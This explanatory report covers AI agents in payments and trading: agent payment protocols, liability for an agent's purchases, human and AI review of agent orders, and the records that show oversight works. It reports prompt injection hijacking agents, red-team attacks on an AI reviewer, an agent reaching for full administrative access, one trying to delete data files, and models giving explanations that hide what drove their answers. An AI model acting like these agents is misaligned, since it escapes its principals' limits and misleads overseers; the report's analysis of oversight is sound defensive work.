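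To let an agent pay by Visa, the customer registers her card with the agent and confirms her identity. Visa then replaces the card number with a token that only that agent can use, within limits set by her instruction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also lets the agent sign its messages to online shops. PYMNTS's *The KYA Moment* adds that merchants can use the protocol to tell the card issuer that a verified agent, rather than an unknown bot, started the purchase. According to Tang, Visa requires agent providers to register, verify the customer's instruction, enforce controls that match it, and keep records of each transaction.

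Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses registered agents and tokens. In March 2026 the company added Verifiable Intent, a signed record developed with Google that links the customer, her instruction and the resulting purchase. Each company involved in the payment sees only the parts of the record it needs.

| System | What the customer signs or confirms | What the seller sees | What is left as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
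| AP2 | An exact basket, or an intent with conditions | The signed basket or intent | Signed mandates for the request, basket and payment |
| Visa | Her card registration and an instruction with limits | A token and a signed message that identifies the agent | The instruction and the provider's transaction records |
| Mastercard | Her card registration and an instruction with limits | A token and the parts of the signed record it needs | One signed record from instruction to purchase |

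A simpler approach is to give the agent its own card, as Robinhood does. Freshfields also describes prepaid "AI wallets" that an agent can spend from without approval until the money runs out. Both cap the loss reliably, but they leave little evidence of what the customer wanted. For example, a card with a €250 limit would allow a €240 hotel booking even if the customer had asked for a flight.

The bank may not have that evidence either, and it cannot enforce a mandate it hasn't received. 11:FS's *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce* warns that an agent's purchase can look like any other card payment, and that the payment message may contain very little about the agent or the customer's limits.

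A signed mandate for a specific basket states an exact price and seller. It could satisfy EU authentication law if the customer's bank accepts the signature as its own authentication. The new EU regulation would require the bank to have an outsourcing agreement with any technology company that provides and verifies the authentication factors. However secure its signature, an intent mandate with a maximum price and no seller fails the dynamic linking requirement, which ties authentication to a specific amount and payee.

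### A €240 flight

Suppose a customer in Madrid tells her agent on Monday morning to book a Friday flight to Rome for no more than €250. She signs an intent mandate and goes into a meeting. The agent finds a ticket for €240 at an online travel agency she has never heard of, and pays with her card.

Under current EU rules, her bank would normally send a prompt to her phone showing €240 and the agency's name. If she approves it, she has seen who the seller is, and the payment is clearly authorised. If she is still in her meeting and misses the prompt, the payment fails and the agent must try again later, perhaps at a higher price.

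The €240 payment could go through without a prompt only under the low-risk exemption, because it is too large for the small payment exemption and the agency is neither a regular nor a trusted payee. For card payments of up to €250, the low-risk exemption requires the provider's fraud rate to be no higher than 0.06%. If the ticket cost €260, the next band would apply and the maximum would be 0.01%. Whether a person approves the payment may therefore depend on a payment company's fraud rate last quarter.

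If the payment goes through without a prompt, she may dispute it. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects the outcome of such disputes to depend on whether the customer authorised the specific payee, amount and timing. The amount is within her limit. She never approved the agency, but she has probably consented if she and her bank had agreed that the agent could choose the seller. If they had not, the payment may be unauthorised.

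In that case the bank would have to refund her by the end of the next business day. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026) reports the Court's October ruling that a bank must refund on time even if it believes the customer was grossly negligent, for example by entering her login details on a fake website. The bank can try to recover the money from her afterwards, but if it did not require strong authentication, it can succeed only if she acted fraudulently.

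If the travel agency is fake and the ticket never arrives, PSD2 gives her no refund for a payment she authorised. She would have to rely on the card network's chargeback rules, which usually cover goods and services that never arrive. The new EU regulation would not give her a refund either, because it refunds impersonation fraud only when the criminal posed as the customer's own bank.

A customer in London would face the same authentication rules but have better protection if she paid by credit card. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, the card issuer is liable along with the seller for a breach of contract on purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000. If the agent paid by bank transfer, she might be able to claim under the UK's scam reimbursement rules, which cover up to £85,000 and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. Freshfields thinks regulators might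 allocate losses from agent fraud in a similar way. But the reimbursement rules were written for people tricked into paying, and here the fraudster tricked only her agent.

In New York, no law would require a prompt to approve the payment. If she paid by debit card, Regulation E would probably treat the payment as authorised, even if the agent had spent €400. If she paid by credit card, she could dispute the charge for a ticket that never arrived.

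| Regime | Must she approve the €240 payment? | The ticket is real but she dislikes it | The seller is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Usually, unless the provider treats it as low-risk | No refund if she consented to the agent's choice of seller | Card chargeback |
| UK | Usually, with similar exemptions | The same as in the EU | Card chargeback, or section 75 for a credit card. Unclear for a bank transfer |
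| US, debit card | No | Probably no refund | Card chargeback. Regulation E probably does not help |
| US, credit card | No | No refund if the seller delivered what it promised | She can dispute the charge with the card issuer |

The hardest dispute may concern a genuine ticket. Tang gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all of the customer's conditions but leaves her one hour to clear customs and check her bags in again. She could argue that she obviously wanted a flight she could catch, and the provider could reply that the mandate she signed set no minimum connection time. Her signature shows which conditions she set, but not whether she meant to accept such a short connection. If the provider refuses to pay, she would have to sue over €240.

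A narrower mandate could have prevented some of this. If hers had allowed only airlines as sellers and only refundable tickets, the purchase would have been outside it, and she could have used the signed mandate as evidence against the provider.

### Approving each payment or approving a mandate

If she had approved each payment herself, she would have seen the unfamiliar seller before she lost any money. Because each approval works for only one amount and payee, it also stops a hijacked agent from sending the money somewhere else. The approval gives the bank and the seller strong evidence that the payment was authorised.

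A person can still approve a fraudulent payment. Osborne Clarke notes that fraudsters increasingly manipulate people into making payments instead of attacking the authentication process. Between October 2024 and June 2025, UK customers made 126,000 claims that they had been deceived into sending money, according to the *Joint response from the Financial Conduct Authority and the Payment Systems Regulator*. An agent could make this worse, because customers may assume that it has already checked the seller. If it asks them to approve 40 purchases a month, they will also probably stop reading the prompts.

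Approving a mandate is more convenient, and the agent can buy a cheap ticket before it sells out. It may also protect her from being rushed, since she sets the limits before any fraudster calls. But a mandate keeps working after something has gone wrong. A mandate for a single purchase of up to €250 puts €250 at risk, while one that allows €250 a day could lose her €7,500 if nobody notices for 30 days that the agent has been hijacked.

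For most people, the better choice is a mandate that lets the agent pay familiar sellers and a prompt before it pays new ones. Tang also recommends that providers pause for confirmation when the seller, amount or type of payment is unusual. The agent could buy groceries all month without interrupting the user, and ask once before booking a flight. A travel agency could hold the fare for ten minutes while the user decides, and the mandate could specify what the agent should do if the user doesn't answer.

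Her bank should write that prompt, using the details in the payment request. If the agent writes it, a fraudster who has fooled the agent can also influence what she reads. The prompt may then describe the fake travel agency as a well-reviewed airline partner.

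## Whether people can review agent actions at scale

If 40 payment prompts a month are too many for a customer to read, reviewing orders is much harder for a firm whose agents send thousands a day. The firm must also pay reviewers and hold each order while they read it.

### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose an investment firm's agents send 20,000 orders a day and a person has to approve each one. At 90 seconds per order, the reviews take 500 hours a day. If each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, the firm needs about 83 reviewers. At $600 a day each, they cost about $50,000 a day, or $2.50 per order.

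Approval triggers could instead select 100 orders for review at five minutes each. That takes a little over eight hours in total, which two reviewers can manage for $1,200 a day. A reviewer with five minutes can read the client's instructions and look at the rest of the portfolio, while one with 90 seconds may only have time to check the price and size, which software does better.

Even 83 reviewers are too few if orders arrive unevenly. If 2,000 orders come in during the first 15 minutes of trading, each reviewer can review ten in that time, leaving 1,170 in the queue. Clearing those would take another 21 minutes even if no more arrived. The firm could hire extra reviewers for the morning rush, but they would have little to do by lunchtime.

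A person who reviews an order also checks only the agent's last step. The FSB draft warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make a mistake in any of them. If each order took 200 steps and a person spent ten seconds reviewing each one, the firm would need about 1,850 reviewers.

Human review is even harder to scale for payments. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that, at the bank whose analysts approve new fraud rules, systems monitor more than 80 million signals a day. Reviewing each signal for one second would take about 3,700 people, so the analysts review rules instead.

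### What the delay costs

The price of a share can change while an order waits for approval. Traders measure a share's volatility as the standard deviation of its returns over a year. If each price change is independent of the last, the typical move grows with the square root of time. A US trading year has 252 days of six and a half hours, or 5,896,800 seconds, so for a share with 30% annual volatility the typical move in 90 seconds is:

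30% × √(90 ÷ 5,896,800) ≈ 0.12%

That is $12 on a $10,000 order. Prices typically move 0.21% in five minutes and 0.44% in the 21 minutes it takes to clear the morning queue. They usually move more just after the market opens, when the queue is longest.

Price moves during the delay are as likely to help the client as to hurt her. An agent that rebalances a pension portfolio will buy at slightly higher prices on some days and slightly lower prices on others, so the delay costs almost nothing on average.

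If an agent buys because it expects the price to rise within minutes, the delay is expensive because some of the rise happens while the order waits. A price limit adds to the problem. If the agent may pay at most 0.1% more than the price when it wrote the order, the market will be above that limit about one time in five after 90 seconds, and the order won't fill. The client then misses shares that rose past the limit but still buys those that fell.

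An agent that quotes prices to other traders cannot wait for a person to approve each trade. If it earns 0.02% on each trade, the typical price move in 90 seconds is six times its margin. Faster traders would buy from it whenever the price had risen and sell to it whenever the price had fallen.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review pays for itself, on average, if

p × c × L > w + d

where p is the chance that the order is wrong, c is the share of wrong orders that reviewers catch, L is the loss from a wrong order, w is the cost of the reviewer's time and d is the average cost of the delay. The table uses invented but plausible numbers for three orders. In each case, a wrong order loses 5% of its value.

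| | $10,000 rebalancing order | $2 million rebalancing order | $2 million order based on breaking news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the order is wrong | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Share of wrong orders caught | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss from a wrong order | $500 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Average loss avoided | $0.25 | $250 | $250 |
| Reviewer's time | $2.50 | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| Average cost of delay | About zero | About zero | $400 |
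| Is the review worth it? | No | Yes | No |

The $400 figure is based on the assumption that the news trade loses an average of 0.02% of its value during a five-minute review. The firm could make that trade safer without delaying it by setting a lower hard limit.

Average losses are a poor guide when a single loss could destroy the firm. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes, and any firm in its position would have paid far more than the average loss to avoid that. A firm should therefore hold some very large orders for approval even if the sum in the table is slightly negative, for the same reason that people buy fire insurance.

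The hardest number to estimate is c. Most firms know what their reviewers cost, but few know how many mistakes they catch.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer overrode hundreds of warnings with one click, and the firm sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake. The trader was using ordinary software rather than an AI agent but, like a person who approves an agent's orders, had to look at a screen and decide whether to go ahead. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a minute-by-minute account.

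On a UK bank holiday, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. A spreadsheet tool for building baskets of shares was not working, so the trader typed the order directly into the order management system. The trader entered 58 million in the quantity field instead of the value field, and the system processed the order as 58 million units of a share index priced at about $7,684 each. It created orders to sell shares in 349 companies for a total of $444 billion, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

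The trader checked the value, but in a field that depended on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used a price of minus one and showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. The list included 65 hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The basket had also triggered a soft block on its total value, set at $100 million, but that warning needed market data too and showed only that the value could not be found.

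The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft blocks at once, and chose to override them without scrolling down. The hard blocks still stopped every order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares. A last pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Control | Who or what acted | Value stopped | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
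| Hard blocks on single orders | Software | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| Soft blocks and final confirmation | The trader | None | $196 billion |
| Checks on arrival in the trading system | Software | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Suspensions during trading | Software | $163 billion | About $25 billion |
| Cancellation at 9:10 | The trader | Everything not yet sold | $1.4 billion sold |

A trading algorithm began selling in small slices and would have continued all day. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes. At 9:07 the trader checked another screen, which tracks the desk's risk. It should have shown that the desk owned about $1.1 billion of shares, but it showed that the desk had sold $800 million more than it owned, and the figure was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the orders.

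Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33.9 million. Both fines reflect a 30% discount for settling.

The staff monitoring the trading did not help. The usual team was on leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders and escalated none of them, although it was phoning around the firm to ask why the market was falling. Another team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the incident at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything.

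Automatic controls stopped or suspended about 94% of the mistaken basket, and the soft blocks stopped none of it. Both regulators criticised the firm for letting traders click through the badly designed pop-up so easily. But a shorter list of warnings might not have been enough, because the trader also accepted the final confirmation, which showed one very large number. The trader had already checked the value once and seen the expected figure, and may have treated the later steps as a formality.

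The same thing could easily happen to someone who approves an agent's orders. If she first reads the agent's own summary, such as "small rebalancing trade, $58,000", she may not look closely at the figures below it. A better soft block would make her enter the amount she expects before she sees the order, and software could then compare it with the order's amount. In Citigroup's case, the software would have compared $58 million with $444 billion.

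Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and the FCA found that a similar block in London would have prevented the incident. The firm added one there 11 days after the incident, set at $4 billion, and cut the limit on each order in a basket from $2 billion to $250 million. The firm still needs warnings that people read, because a $4 billion limit would allow a $3 billion basket, more than 50 times what the trader meant to sell.

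An earlier incident at the same firm shows that staff can miss a problem even when they respond to an alert. In May 2018, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price to transfer a client's position. The exchange rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it up and sent an order for 2 million shares, but did not notice the rejected sale until the market had closed. The purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The monitoring screen did not link the two orders or rank alerts by size.

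### How often people catch a bad request

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students watch instruments in a simulated cockpit. Students without a computer aid responded correctly to 97% of a set of events, while students whose usually reliable aid failed to flag those events responded correctly to 59%.

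Experienced reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes, but they still miss many. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced group rated 80% and 20% correctly.

Neither study involved people approving an agent's actions. The closest evidence comes from programming, in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software and can ask for permission before running each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request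 with a clearly dangerous command.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command they were shown. An AI reviewer built by Anthropic blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the AI reviewer blocked a command that the person had approved, and in six cases the person blocked a command that the AI reviewer had approved. Testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

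Figures from ordinary use fit this pattern. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are safe, so that rate may be right, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, 62% of users had also at some point turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

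The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often than single commands and are easier to judge because they show what the agent is trying to do. The rejection rate suggests that users read the plans, which is a good argument for having a portfolio manager approve trades in batches instead of one at a time. It doesn't prove that users catch more mistakes, because they may reject plans for reasons of taste rather than safety.

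Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the AI reviewer the default, so it had an interest in people scoring low. It did not report how many safe commands the AI reviewer blocked in the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects and lost nothing if they approved a bad command, whereas a trader could lose her job. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the command was obviously dangerous, while a bad order often looks like any other order. The rate at a financial firm could be higher or lower than 13.6%, and the firm can find out only by planting errors among the orders its own staff review.

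If the rate did apply to the firm with 83 reviewers, reviewing every order would be a very poor use of money. Suppose 20 of its 20,000 daily orders are wrong. Each reviewer would see a wrong order about once every four days, and together they would catch about three a day, at a cost of roughly $18,000 per wrong order caught. Each reviewer would also take only 75 minutes to reach 50 orders, the point at which the testers had become much less alert.

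If the approval triggers send two reviewers 100 orders that include ten of the 20 wrong ones, the two need to catch only three of the ten to match the other team of 83 reviewers, at about a fortieth of the cost. They should catch more than three, because they have five minutes per order and one order in ten is wrong. Even if a reviewer had only a 13.6% chance of catching a mistake, reviewing the $2 million rebalancing order would avoid an average loss of $68 for about $8 of the reviewer's time.

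### What firms and officials conclude

Many firms and regulators have concluded that people cannot approve everything an agent does, but they disagree on what should replace that approval. In late 2025 the Bank of England held three roundtables on AI with banks and insurers. Jakubowski (2026) gave the strongest account of what they said, in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*. The Bank of England (2026) was milder in its own summary, writing that the rise of agentic AI "challenged" the human-in-the-loop concept. Several participants wanted risk management to focus more on testing, monitoring and guardrails around AI outputs.

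The participants' firms would have to pay for the reviewers, and most of them saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Their complaint is still consistent with the arithmetic, which gives the same result whoever does it.

The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar discussion in February among members from banks, technology companies and universities. They expected that keeping a human in the loop might become "increasingly strained" as firms move agents from the back office to market-facing work. One member thought errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's parts in real time, not only its outputs.

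Some members also had doubts about alternatives such as kill switches. Agents may act too fast for people to use a kill switch in time, and using one could cause damage if it also stopped payments across the financial system. Members suggested that circuit breakers set in advance, which would pause the system automatically, might be appropriate for certain higher-risk uses.

In June, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that it would probably be unrealistic to have a person involved in everything agents do, and that finance may need more sophisticated ways to govern agents and hold people accountable for them. She also suggested that market-wide guardrails might limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Alexander reported that regulators were more critical, calling human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to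 manage generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process instead.

Naming a responsible person is sensible, because a clerk who approves one order can't fix a badly designed agent. But it doesn't stop a $5 million payment to the wrong account, so a person or a system still has to check the payment before it goes out.

The FSB draft accepted that real-time human monitoring becomes impractical as firms use more agents, and that effective monitoring may need another AI agent. MSP Advisory objected that the draft names the risks of agents precisely and then "governs them with the weakest tools available". This criticism is fair when applied to a general promise to monitor, but less fair to the draft's proposal that two people approve payments above a certain value, which is a strong control if both look at the payment. The FSB's final text went further in this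 direction, Reuters reported.

Human approval of rare, large or irreversible actions has some unexpected support. Anthropic presents evidence that people are bad at reviewing commands, but still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Singapore's framework for agents also advises human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. Reviewing a large payment takes about as much work as reviewing a small one, so review is more worthwhile when the possible loss is larger. Reviewers are also less likely to tire if they see five requests a day instead of 240.

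Requiring approval for rare actions has its own weaknesses. A reviewer who sees one large transfer a month may not remember what a normal one looks like, so she needs past transfers for comparison. Harmful actions can also be small. The agent that put $300,000 of a retired client's savings into risky bonds did so in $20,000 orders.

UK regulators have not yet settled whether people can review agent actions at scale. The Bank of England told Parliament that its Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and markets.

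### Using AI to review AI

An AI reviewer is a second model that checks an agent's proposed actions before they take effect. It can read all 20,000 orders, and in Anthropic's experiment its success rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. It can also compare an action with the request behind it, which a limit on price or size cannot do. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent told to set up read-only access to billing records tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the AI reviewer caught the mismatch.

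The Asian Banker reports that some regulators in IOSCO are also experimenting with AI that assesses other AI systems. Under the FSB draft, monitoring AI would alert people when an agent went outside its set limits, and the firm and its staff would remain accountable.

AI reviewers also help against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an agent. Anthropic commissioned a test from Trajectory Labs, an outside company, which made 720 attempts to trick each of several agents into harmful acts such as fraud or leaking data. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attempts succeeded when it ran without restrictions, and just under 6% succeeded when OpenAI's automatic review was on. Anthropic's models resisted almost every attempt even without a reviewer, so the test provides little evidence of how much Anthropic's own reviewer added.

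A determined attacker can still get past a reviewer. Anthropic's reviewer initially missed 12% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research designed to get past it. The miss rate fell to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, partly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Anthropic notes that real traffic is less hostile than these attacks, but a fraudster who wants an agent's money would be as persistent as Apollo was.

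The number of people the firm still needs depends on how often the AI reviewer raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 2% of the 20,000 orders and each flagged order gets five minutes of human attention, the firm needs six reviewers. At 0.5%, it needs two. If the AI reviewer also catches 18 of the 20 wrong orders, then at the 2% rate people would review about 418 flagged orders, of which about 400 are correct. A person who approved everything would be right 96% of the time, so approval fatigue could easily return.

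The most serious risk is that the AI reviewer makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose the agent gets 200 orders wrong and the reviewer misses 10% of ordinary mistakes. If the two make mistakes independently, 20 wrong orders get through. If half of the wrong orders come from misunderstandings the reviewer shares, it passes all 100 of those and 10 of the other 100, so 110 get through. Its catch rate falls from 90% to 45%, and a test that used only ordinary mistakes would not show this.

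Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap but may not remove it. Members of the Bank of England's consortium pointed out that firms can suffer related failures even when their AI models differ, because the systems depend on the same services. For example, if the agent and the reviewer use the same incorrect price feed, both will rate a bad order as cheap. At Citigroup, missing market data corrupted both the value the trader checked and the warning about the basket's size.

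The reviewer should therefore get its prices from a different source and read the client's original instructions instead of the agent's summary. The firm can also test the reviewer on the agent's past mistakes and count how many it approves. Hard limits should stay outside both models so that they still work when both models are wrong.

People who review orders after an AI reviewer need some protection from its influence. The students in the cockpit experiment missed events because the computer had not flagged them, and a portfolio manager may assume that any order the AI reviewer passed is fine. The screen could hide the AI's verdict until she has recorded her own. She could also check a daily random sample of the orders that nobody would otherwise see.

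In Claude Code, after the AI reviewer has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking a person. Three blocked orders in a row would be a good reason to pause a trading agent and have someone reread its mandate, since the agent has probably misunderstood the task and not only the last order.

The firm also has to plan for when the AI reviewer stops working. Two people can approve at most 480 orders at 90 seconds each, so they cannot take over from software that checks 20,000. Letting the orders through unchecked would remove the control when something has already gone wrong. It is safer for the agents to stop opening new positions while the two reviewers handle margin payments and orders that reduce risk.

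## Keeping evidence that human oversight works

A firm that has cut the number of orders needing human approval to 100 a day still has to convince an examiner that its two reviewers read those orders. Only a few securities regulators use real-time monitoring tools, according to IOSCO's *Supervisory Toolkit for AI Use in Capital Markets* (2026), so most will judge the reviewers from records, perhaps a year after the trade.

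Books-and-records rules, most of them older than AI agents, require firms to keep orders, client agreements and written procedures, but no single rule lists the records that would show human oversight works. Two non-binding documents from 2026 give advice specific to AI.

The first is the IOSCO toolkit, published in May to help securities regulators supervise firms. It covers all types of AI system, including agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Recordkeeping and reporting is one of its four main subjects. The toolkit also suggests examination questions, which a firm can use to guess what an examiner will ask. IOSCO planned to look next at how firms keep records of their AI systems, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey*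 (2026), so more specific expectations may follow.

The US Treasury released the other document, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, in February. ZwillGen expects it to become an important reference in examinations and internal audits (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026). Many of its 230 control objectives call for a named owner and evidence that would survive an audit, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework*. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* notes that the framework sorts the controls by stage of AI adoption, so a firm with one trading agent need not start with all 230.

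The table lists the records in the order they arise. The US retention periods come from SEC Rule 17a-4, *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, as published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

| Record | Main source | How long a US broker-dealer must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry and named owner | IOSCO toolkit and Treasury framework (advice) | No specific period |
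| Mandate and limits | Rule 17a-4 and the market access rule (binding) | Three years for the client's written authority. Descriptions of controls until three years after the firm stops using them |
| Test results and changes | RTS 6 (binding in the EU and UK) | No specific period |
| Action log | Rule 17a-3 for orders (binding). FINRA for prompts, outputs and model versions (advice) | Six years for the daily record of trades, three for the details of each order |
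| Approval record | FINRA Rules 3110 and 3260 for some reviews and approvals (binding) | Depends on the type of record |
| Overrides and incidents | RTS 6 for overrides (binding in the EU and UK) | Three years for internal messages about them |
| Periodic review | Market access rule and RTS 6 (binding) | Three years for the market access review and certificate |

US investment advisers and futures brokers generally have to keep their records for five years, as EU and UK firms do with order data. Where FINRA's rules require a record but don't set a retention period, the default is six years. The simplest policy is to keep everything about an order, including its approval, for at least six years, because the order details are of little use without the approval record.

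### Before the agent starts

An inventory entry should state what the agent does, which accounts it can reach, who supplies the model, which employee is responsible for the agent and how closely people oversee it. A-Team Insight reports that the FSB has encouraged authorities to monitor how much human oversight automated systems have. ipushpull's *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms* says IOSCO expects supervisors to work out for themselves which of four levels of oversight a system has, from full human control to none. ipushpull sells software for documenting those levels, but its advice to record one for each workflow is sound.

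An examiner can test a firm's inventory of agents by comparing it with other records. If the firm's brokers have issued 12 access keys for automated trading but the inventory lists only nine agents, the firm has to explain the other three keys.

The firm should also keep every version of the mandate and the limits set around it, with start and end dates. If the firm raised an agent's order limit from $25,000 to $50,000 on 3 November, an examiner looking at a $40,000 order from 2 November would need the old limit to see that the order should have waited for approval. The market access rule, as reprinted by Nasdaq, also requires brokers to keep a written description of their controls. The description should match the software settings, since an examiner may ask for both.

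The firm should also keep test results. For every material change to trading software, RTS 6 requires a record of when it happened, what changed, who made it and who approved it (European Commission). If a supplier updates the model overnight, the approver's entry could be blank. The firm should treat a blank as a reason to pause the agent until someone has tested the new version.

The firm should also label the conditions of each test, as DX Research Group recommends, because a simulation, a replay of old data and a small live trial test different things. It should state exactly what it counted. DX Research Group reports that 99.9% of its agents' valid submitted transactions settled successfully, which shows that the software could complete trades, but not that the trades were sensible.

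### While the agent trades

SEC Rule 17a-3 (eCFR, *Records to be made by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*) requires US brokers to record every order, whether or not it executes. The record must include the order's terms, any change or cancellation, the account, and when the broker received the order and sent it on. The broker must also record the employee responsible for the account, anyone else who entered the order for the customer, and whether the broker used its own discretion.

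The rule has no field for an agent. If a customer's own agent sends the order, the broker only has to note that the customer entered it electronically. The rule also doesn't clearly cover an order that an agent proposed and a reviewer rejected, because the proposal may never have become an order or instruction. A firm should keep rejected proposals anyway, since they are some of its best evidence that reviewers don't approve proposals automatically.

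FINRA suggests filling some of these gaps by storing prompts and outputs and tracking which model version the firm used and when. A complete log would connect the client's mandate, the data given to the agent, its proposal, the result of each automatic check, the order the broker received and the resulting trade. DX Research Group kept records of this kind for the millions of model runs in its trial, so the volume of data is not a good excuse for not keeping a log. Because such logs contain clients' holdings and instructions, the firm should restrict who can read them.

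Brokers that store records electronically under Rule 17a-4 must either make them impossible to alter or keep a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion. The SEC's 2022 amendments to the rule address both methods (Federal Register (2022)). Brokers must also be able to produce the records immediately, in a form people can read. An agent should have no permission to edit its own log, especially since one agent in the FSB's insurance case study tried to delete data files. If the supplier runs the agent on its own servers, the firm should save its own copy of the log each day.

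A log is also more convincing if it agrees with records that the firm doesn't control. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their trading logs with information from exchanges, brokers and others. If the broker has 412 orders from an agent and the firm's log has 409, the three missing orders matter more than the rest because they show that the log is incomplete.

### One approval record

In the earlier example, a wealth manager's agent wanted to move $9,000 of a client's money into a cheaper bond fund that was not on its approved list. The order waited for the portfolio manager. Her approval might leave this record:

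| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposal | Sell 180 units of Bond Fund C at no less than $49.95 and buy 360 units of Bond Fund K at no more than $25.05 |
| Why it waited | Fund K is new, and the week's trades exceed $100,000 |
| Mandate | Version 3: 60% shares, 40% investment-grade bonds, no more than 20% in any one fund |
| What the approver saw | Both orders, the portfolio before and after, the client's instructions and saved fact sheets for both funds |
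| Market state | Fund C at $50.00 bid, $50.04 offered. Fund K at $24.98 bid, $25.00 offered. Prices two seconds old, no stress trigger |
| Agent's stated reason | "Similar bonds at a lower annual fee" |
| Options offered | Approve, reject, return for changes, or send to a second reviewer |
| Approver | The portfolio manager, logged in with a password and a code from her phone |
| Time taken | Opened at 10:42:10, fact sheet for Fund K opened at 10:43:02, decision at 10:46:25 (4 minutes 15 seconds) |
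| Decision and reason | Approved. "K holds only investment-grade bonds of similar maturity to C. Fee is 0.05% against 0.20%, saving $13.50 a year. Switch costs about $7." |
| Validity | Ten minutes, for these two orders only |
| Software | Model version, instruction version 12 and the list of tools available to the agent |
| Result | Sent at 10:46:26. Sold at $50.00 and bought at $25.00. Broker's reference numbers attached |

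Suppose Fund K falls 6% over the next year and the client complains. An examiner who has never met the portfolio manager can use the broker's reference numbers to find her approval and check whether the broker received the orders she approved. He can compare the saved prices with the exchange's data to see whether she had accurate figures. The saved fact sheet shows what she could have learned about the fund on the day she approved the orders, even if the fund has since changed its holdings.

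He can then use the record to distinguish between different kinds of failure. If the fact sheet listed risky bonds, the manager missed them. If it listed only safe bonds and the fund bought risky ones later, the approval was reasonable, but someone should have noticed the change. If everything matches, the client may simply have lost money because bond prices fell.

He still can't tell whether she spent all four minutes reading. The reason she gave is better evidence, because it contains facts from the fact sheet and a calculation that the agent did not supply.

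### Why the agent's explanation may be wrong

The record keeps the agent's reason separate from the manager's because a language model's explanation may not describe what caused its decision. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models example questions in which the correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

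Similarly, in the bond fund example, the agent wrote that it chose Fund K for its lower fee, but it may have favoured the fund because it came first in a list. DX Research Group's tests with fee statements suggest that an agent may mention fees in its log more because of how its instructions are laid out than because fees influenced the trade.

The firm can test an explanation by changing one input and running the decision again. Suppose it swaps the two funds' fees so that Fund K is more expensive, and runs the task 20 times. If the agent still chooses Fund K 18 times, the lower fee was probably not the main reason. The firm could then reorder the list to see whether the agent's choice changes.

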